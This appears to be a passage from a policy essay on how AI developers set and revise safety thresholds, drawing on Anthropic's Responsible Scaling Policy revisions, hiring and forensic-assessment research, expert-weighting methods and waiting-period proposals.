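| Selection before the reform | Change | Effect on the gender gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests only | Hid candidates' names | Fell by 0.5 percentage points, from 1.5 |
| Interviews and oral exams only | Replaced them with an anonymous written test | Fell by 7 points, from almost 17 |
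| Interviews and oral exams only | Kept them and added an anonymous written test | Fell by 5.9 points, from almost 17 |
| Written tests and interviews | Hid names on the written test | No change on average |
| Written tests and interviews | Hid names on the written test and dropped the interview | No reduction |

Hiding names on the written part of a mixed procedure helped only when that part counted for enough of the final score. Similarly, an AI company's fixed cut-offs for automated tests might make little difference if its reviewers could decide how much those tests count. Dropping the interview did not help. Mocanu infers that losing useful information from the interviews cancelled out the gain from removing the interviewers' bias.

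In this system, officials well above the hiring managers chose the methods, and fixed rules turned the scores into job offers, so a manager who disliked the result could not reweight the exam. However, the study measures fairness between men and women, not how well the new employees did their jobs. The reform also hid candidates' identities, so the study can't show what fixed rules would have achieved alone.

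### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it seven times between October 2024 and May 2026. Two of the revisions were mostly clarifications and adjustments to thresholds. The other five changed what the company had to do:

| Version | Gave Anthropic more room | Bound it more tightly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model is far enough below the threshold; full testing every six months instead of three | Added a threshold for AI research and more internal and outside comment |
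| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Nothing |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Added published safety roadmaps and reports that quantify risk |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Nothing | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews |

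Some of the changes bound the company more tightly, but most of these added reporting, review or thresholds that were further from being reached. The revisions of May 2025 and February 2026, by contrast, removed obligations that were about to become burdensome.

The first of these concerned the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The ASL-3 standard requires protection against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and the company's own employees. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state.

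The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term that includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, however little skill they have. It still covers insiders without such access, who are the employees least able to steal the weights. At a company whose main business is training models, the exclusion could apply to a good part of the technical staff.

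Anthropic called this a minor revision. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, eight days after the revision took effect. It is unclear from the dates alone whether Anthropic needed the change to comply, since its security may already have met the older wording. If it did need the change, the revision turned a breach into compliance without making the weights any safer.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Stopping an engineer from stealing something she handles every day is far harder than keeping strangers out, and a standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers might sensibly leave that problem to a higher level. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. But the company could have made this case in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard and specified which attackers the standard covered.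 By May 2025, Anthropic knew which model was about to require the standard and how good its security was.

### The end of the commitment to pause

The February 2026 revision went much further. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the weights were at risk, delete them. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected it would rarely need the harsher steps.

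Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The short entry for version 3.0 in Anthropic's public log mentions the new roadmaps and risk reports but not the pause, and refers readers elsewhere for the reasoning. Anthropic no longer had to pause, but in April version 3.1 clarified that it was still free to do so "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate".

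The timing was again awkward, because two weeks before replacing the policy, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But this pattern is weak evidence of bad faith. A company learns little about a threshold until its models get close to it, and it then discovers the rule's faults and burdens at about the same time. An honest company would therefore tend to revise its rules at the same moments as a self-serving one.

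Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that rigid commitments made in ignorance can force a company to do the wrong thing. If Anthropic stopped while less careful competitors carried on, companies with weaker safeguards might end up with the most capable models. He also argues that such commitments encourage people to follow the letter of a rule and forget its purpose. A mild case arose in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the extra time had produced better tests, so meeting the deadline would have made the evaluation worse. Finally, Karnofsky argues that harsh automatic consequences distort the assessment of risk, through the pressure described in "When interested parties do the scoring".

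Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz answer that people relied on the promises. An engineer may have chosen to work at Anthropic because of them, and a lawmaker may have thought regulation less urgent. The critics also object that under a flexible policy, outsiders can only trust the company. A promise to pause matters most when the company would rather not pause, so a promise it keeps only when it still agrees adds nothing to its judgment at the time.

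Anthropic had warned in a footnote to version 2.2 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Careful readers therefore knew that the promise was conditional, although the policy's opening summary called it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The footnote also weakens the claim of ignorance, because it shows that Anthropic had foreseen the problem of reckless competitors. Karnofsky's argument is stronger on the tests, because Anthropic had not foreseen how ambiguous they would become (see "Immature measurements of AI capability").

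### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides could accept that some rules are bad and that some companies abuse their freedom to amend them, but they differ over how common each problem is. Suppose a rule would order 100 pauses, 30 of which would do more harm than good. A company that can amend the rule avoids all 30 mistakes, but it may also talk itself out of some of the 70 needed pauses. If the two errors are equally bad, the freedom to amend does more good than harm as long as the company skips fewer than 30 of the 70, or 43%. If wrongly carrying on is five times as bad as wrongly pausing, the limit falls to 6 of the 70, or 9%.

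| Pauses that would be mistakes | Share of needed pauses the company can drop before its freedom does net harm, if both errors are equally bad | The same share, if carrying on wrongly is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 11% | 2% |
| 30 in 100 | 43% | 9% |
| 50 in 100 | 100% | 20% |

Karnofsky's argument is strongest if good rules are very hard to foresee, as in the bottom row. The critics' argument is strongest if the rule is mostly sound, or if a mistaken release could be catastrophic. In either case, even a fairly trustworthy company could do net harm by amending its rule.

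Anthropic's record partly supports the view that good rules are hard to foresee. Within 13 months of its first policy, Anthropic had dropped tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or be too strict. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It had also decided that its original threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own was too low to require ASL-3 safeguards. But a company that wanted looser rules would find reasons like these persuasive, and the evidence for them comes mainly from Anthropic.

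The calculation also assumes that a rigid rule actually triggers the pause. If the pressure Karnofsky describes keeps the company from finding that a threshold has been crossed, the case for a rigid rule is weaker.

### Whether the experiments apply to a rule its owner can amend

The commitment experiments worked because participants fixed their criteria before seeing the case and could not change them afterward. A company that can amend its policy after testing a model is more like the participants who never committed.

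A written policy still has one advantage over having no criteria. The studies of shifting criteria suggest that people may not notice when they shift their own. A company that has to publish each new version of its policy and log the differences will notice, and outsiders can object. Critics could dispute Anthropic's change on insiders because the company had published both versions. But publication does little to stop a company that sincerely believes its reasons for a change, and a log helps less when an entry leaves out the most important reason.

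A hiring evaluator who doesn't know whether the educated candidate is the man or the woman can't tell which criteria would favour the man, so she is neutral when she chooses them. But an AI company knows from the start that a looser rule will suit it better, whichever model comes next. Writing the rule early stops the company from tailoring it to a particular model, but the company can still make the rule loose for all models.

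The early bar may even be too high, because a strict promise asks little of a developer while the threshold is years away and earns it credit for responsibility. By the time the developer reaches the threshold, it has already received that credit and now has to accept the restrictions it promised. Both Karnofsky's complaint about commitments made in ignorance and the critics' complaint about broken promises fit this sequence.

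### Notice, outside approval and law

A notice period would bring company policies closer to the experiments. Version 2.2 promised that Anthropic would publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum interval. If the company could tighten its rules at once but had to wait six months before loosening them, then in May 2025 it would have had to judge its security for Claude Opus 4 by the older wording. If it fell short, it could have delayed the release or openly declared an exception. An open exception is better than an amendment in one respect, because the old standard still applies to the next model. Anthropic had already admitted, in October 2024, to four ways in which it had not fully followed its policy.

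A six-month wait to change a rule might be too long if the rule itself turned out to be dangerous, for example by forcing the company to publish details useful to attackers. The wait also leaves the company's interest in looser rules in place, so someone without that interest has to be able to refuse a change.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They also proposed changes to the policy, and either could settle what an ambiguous passage meant. The board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's newer powers concern reviews of the company's risk reports, not a veto over the policy's wording. In Brazil, by contrast, the people who scored the candidates did not choose the methods. An AI company could separate the roles similarly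 by giving the Trust or an outside body the power to block any loosening of the policy. The outsiders would still depend on the company for much of their information, and they might block sound changes they did not understand.

A law would be the hardest rule for a company to rewrite, but it would be a poor place for test scores and cut-offs, which may be out of date within a year. Brazil's constitution avoided that problem by requiring impartial hiring and leaving the methods to officials. A law on AI thresholds could similarly set how companies may change their rules, requiring a minimum notice period, published reasons and independent consent for any loosening. Companies would still run most of the tests, so they could skew the scores, as the German banks did. But a law could also require every company it covers to pause at the same threshold, which would answer much of Karnofsky's worry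 about one company stopping alone.

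## Structured judgment as a middle course

Stopping a company from rewriting its rule is of little use if it has no good rule. The company can still decide in advance which questions its reviewers answer, in what order, and which reviewers work separately, while leaving the conclusion to them. Psychologists and risk analysts have tested several procedures of this kind for assessing offenders, job applicants and engineering hazards. Nobody appears to have tested them on AI threshold calls, so all the evidence for using them there comes from other fields.

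### A checklist with a human conclusion

Forensic psychologists call one such procedure structured professional judgment. Its best-known instrument is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues first published in Canada in 1995. An evaluator considers 20 risk factors for violence. Ten concern the person's history, five their present mental state, and five the circumstances they will face, such as a lack of support. The evaluator then rates overall risk as low, moderate or high. The rating doesn't depend on a total score, and a single factor can justify a "high" rating. An actuarial scale such as the Static-99R, by contrast, adds up item scores mechanically.

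Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2009) compared the approaches in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, a meta-analysis of 118 samples. For new sexual offences, the ratings of reoffenders and other offenders differed by 0.67 standard deviations on actuarial scales, 0.46 with structured judgment and 0.42 with unstructured judgment. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random reoffender would be rated riskier than a random non-reoffender about 68%, 63% and 62% of the time. Structured judgment without a formula was therefore only slightly more accurate than unstructured judgment. In the few studies that let evaluators adjust an actuarial score, the adjustments made it less accurate.

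Other results are more favourable to the HCR-20. In *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (2010), Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid found that nine instruments, including the HCR-20 and several actuarial scales, predicted violence about equally well. But the researchers used the total of the HCR-20's items rather than the assessor's final judgment, so they tested it as a formula. In a 2003 study of 100 forensic psychiatric patients, Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart tested the final judgment and found that it improved on predictions from the total alone. Douglas and Hart helped develop the instrument, however, and designers tend to report better results than independent researchers do.

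An AI company could write a similar checklist, but its factors would come from threat models rather than from records of people who did or did not become violent. The checklist would at least make reviewers consider the same factors for every AI model. If two panels disagreed, they could find out which factor they disagreed on.

### Separate ratings before the overall judgment

Kahneman and Sibony, with the management scholar Dan Lovallo, designed the "mediating assessments protocol" for decisions that a company makes only once (*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, 2019). Before studying the case, the decision-makers list the few assessments on which the decision depends. For an AI model, these might include its knowledge of biology, its practical help in a laboratory and the strength of its safeguards. Different people then make the assessments without knowing each other's results,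 and where possible they rate the case against similar ones. The decision-makers form an overall judgment only once they have all the ratings, because a strong early impression can colour what people notice afterwards.

The evidence comes mostly from hiring. Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) how he redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assign recruits to combat units. Interviewers now asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The new interviews predicted performance much better than the old ones, and the closed-eyes score predicted it as well as the sum of the six trait scores.

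Sackett and colleagues' revised figures for hiring are also higher for structured interviews (.42) than for unstructured ones (.19). But many employers add up the ratings from a structured interview, so these figures are better evidence for rating things separately than for ending with a holistic judgment. A company can limit the harm from a poor final judgment by adding that judgment to the sum as one more rating. According to Meijer and colleagues, this generally doesn't change accuracy unless the overall impression gets a high weight, and it gives assessors a greater sense of control.

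### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Neither procedure shows which reviewers deserve the most trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, and analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Experts estimate the unknown quantity and several others whose true values the analysts already know. For each, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

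About one in ten such ranges should miss. If five out of ten miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose ranges really were 90% reliable would miss five or more only about once in 600 sets of ten. Cooke scores experts on this accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is too low can get no weight.

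Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. When they scored the weighted average of the experts on the same questions used to set the weights, it beat an equally weighted average in 32 studies. In a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. The weighted average then won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy and narrowness. Its ranges were much narrower but less accurate, so a company that mainly fears missing a danger might prefer equal weights.

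This evidence directly concerns combining expert estimates, but most of it comes from fields with more settled science than AI. An AI company could take its test questions from laboratory trials. For example, before Hong and colleagues published their results, reviewers could have estimated the share of novices who would successfully grow cells with AI help, which turned out to be 69%. Their estimates would have shown who could predict how novices perform in a laboratory, but not who could judge the chance of an attack.

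### Thresholds that inform a decision

For a similar reason, Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds should inform people's decisions about AI models but not determine them. They consider the risk estimates too unreliable. Assessors have few incidents to learn from, so they have to rely on risk models and opinion. Rare, extreme events and dangers that nobody has thought of are the hardest to estimate, and researchers still don't understand well why AI systems fail.

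A threshold that only informs decisions can still trigger fixed steps. If a model's estimated risk exceeds it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. Or it might have to run further in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Such a rule determines who must review the case but leaves the conclusion to them. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved.

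Koessler and colleagues only partly address a drawback of their proposal. They argue for risk thresholds partly because companies would have to act on their risk estimates instead of filing them away. If a threshold only informs decisions, some of that benefit is lost. They expect companies to weigh other considerations too, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model, so a company could consider the threshold in every decision and never change one because of it.

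The later *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) deals with unreliable estimates differently. It recommends thresholds with a margin of safety, which independent bodies would help to set. If an eightfold increase in some risk were intolerable and estimates could be too low by a factor of two, the company would set its threshold at a fourfold increase. The threshold could then stay strict despite poor measurements. Newman and colleagues don't show that this would lead to better decisions, and choosing the right margin requires some idea of how large the errors are.

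In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants thresholds with firm consequences. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let the authorities block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. Koessler and colleagues would also rely mainly on capability thresholds, so the two positions conflict less than they may seem to. The agency would face the same measurement problems that companies face now.

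### Rules that need less measurement

A company can also choose a rule that works with poor measurements. Under a burden-of-proof rule, it applies stronger safeguards unless it can rule out the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Reviewers don't have to decide whether the model is dangerous, but they still have to judge whether the chance exceeds 2%, and they may mean different things by "ruled out".

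Such a rule has little downside if further tests can quickly settle the doubt. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes how safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Although rivals were preparing their own releases and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, he delayed the launch. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared.

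Another option is a rule that triggers outside review. The trigger can be as crude as a compute threshold, because it doesn't decide the outcome. But the review has to be able to change the outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. If companies released two frontier models a month and CAISI could evaluate only one, half would be released without a finished review.

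A trigger defined in words rather than numbers can also cause trouble. The Institute points out that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it still has no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report.

A fixed waiting period seems to need the least measurement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try one. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on improving future models. The wait does not depend on the model's test scores. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures "first steps", and Diario TI describes them as experiments rather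 than permanent commitments.

Counting 14 days is mechanical, but deciding whether and when to start the count takes judgment. Someone at Anthropic has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, which could mean beating the company's own best model or everyone else's, on one test or on most. Someone also has to decide when training has ended, since developers often keep training a model after it first works well, and whether a slightly improved version starts a new 14-day count.

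The exemption for safety work requires more judgment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), models that Anthropic has found safe for internal use can still do safety and security research during the wait. The company therefore has to assess a model's safety early in a period meant to give people time to study it. It also has to separate safety research from capabilities research, although a better way to find a model's mistakes could serve both. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws this line itself and that outsiders cannot check it. Embedded evaluators could partly answer the objection if they saw records of how staff used the model.

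The wait is also short. If every generation of models had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could still be up to 26 generations a year. Amodei wants a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow about four to six, and an agency could extend it. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not into 14. But the law would cover only models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small, and a wait of a few months per model would not provide that.

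On the last day, the company still has to decide whether to go ahead. Business Standard notes that no common method exists for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor.

| Rule | What people still have to judge | Cost if the model is harmless | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unless the company can rule out the capability | What counts as ruling it out | Unneeded safeguards | Covers every model once the tests can no longer clear any |
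| Outside review | What the findings mean, and sometimes whether the trigger applies | Reviewers' time, and perhaps a delay | Reviewers may lack the time or power to stop a release |
| Fixed waiting period | Which models and which work it covers | Delay | Ends on schedule, whatever people have learned |

### A hypothetical biology call

Suppose a company combines these ideas to decide whether a new model would give novices enough help making a biological weapon to need stronger safeguards. It divides the task into the five stages that Koessler and colleagues list: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Three raters score each stage, working alone from the same test records. No rater scores more than one stage, so an alarming result at one stage cannot influence the scores at another.

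A score of 0 means that the model helps a novice no more than the internet does. A score of 1 means that it doubles the novice's chance of completing the stage, and 2 means that it quadruples it. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Since each point represents a doubling, scores from different stages can be added, and a total of 3 means an eightfold increase in the chance of overall success. Points on different benchmarks can't be added this way because they have no common meaning.

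Before anyone sees a result, the company decides to take the middle score for each of the five stages and add them up. A total of 3 or more counts as crossing the threshold, and a total of 0 or 1 does not. At 2, the company applies the safeguards while an outside team reviews the case, which combines a margin of safety with a burden of proof.

| Stage | Three raters' scores | Middle score |
|---|---|---|
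| Ideation | 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Acquisition | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Magnification | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Formulation | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Release | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

The total of 2 means a fourfold increase, so the company applies the safeguards and begins the outside review. Using the lowest score for each stage would have given a total of 1, and using the highest would have given 5, a 32-fold increase. The company therefore has to commit beforehand to using the middle score, and it should report the range as well as the total.

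Now suppose a reviewer finds that the formulation tests cut off the model's longer answers. She believes the score there should be 1, which would raise the total to 3. She writes down the fault, her evidence, the score she would change and the result that would prove her wrong. Someone who took no part in the scoring repeats the tests without the fault, and three new raters score them. If she is right, the company corrects that input and keeps the formula. To avoid correcting errors in only one direction, the company also repeats a randomly chosen test that nobody has questioned.

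A manager who thinks the total is too high because the model seems harmless would have to meet the same standard. If he can't name anything to test, the company records his objection and keeps the total. The company could still allow a departure from the total without a new test, but only if somebody outside the release team agreed in writing before the release.

Research on hiring supports this design's separate ratings and simple sum, and the hiring and bail studies give reason to restrict departures. No comparable evidence shows that writing down a departure makes it more accurate, though a written record lets others check it later. If the raters had answered enough questions with known answers, the company could use Cooke's weights instead of the middle scores.

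The formula also leaves out the starting risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the same percentage rise is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with. Likewise, a fourfold increase in a novice's chance of success matters little if that chance was one in a billion, but a great deal if it was one in a hundred. By drawing the line at eightfold, the company has made a judgment about the starting chance, perhaps without noticing.

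### False alarms and false authority

All these procedures favour caution when the evidence is unclear, so they will produce false alarms. Suppose 2 of a company's next 20 models are dangerous and the company can't rule out danger for any of the 20. A burden-of-proof rule would catch both dangerous models and raise 18 false alarms. If each alarm causes a week's delay, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the false alarms add up to about four months. If each causes three months' delay, they add up to four and a half years. A rule that is sensible for adding a filter may therefore be a poor rule for ordering a pause.

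Delay can also weaken a company's competitive position. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. People outside the company can lose out too. A filter on biology questions can block people working on vaccines, and a model helps nobody while its release is delayed. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies tend to ask whether a capability could possibly cause great harm without asking how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

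Structure can also make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". In the biology example, the total of 2 comes from 15 opinions, but a board member who sees only the total may take it for a laboratory result. The forensic experts favoured the side that hired them even though they were filling in a standard form.

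Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar concern about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with a Californian law and has a separate policy of its own. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the regulator and another for real use.

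A holistic judgment can be just as biased as a structured one, and it gives critics less to examine. With the scores for each stage, an outsider could see that the raters disagreed most about ideation, acquisition, magnification and release, and could ask for the records behind those scores. That helps only if the company discloses the individual scores and lets someone independent repeat the tests. If it publishes only the total, the procedure may make the company's conclusion seem more credible than the evidence justifies.
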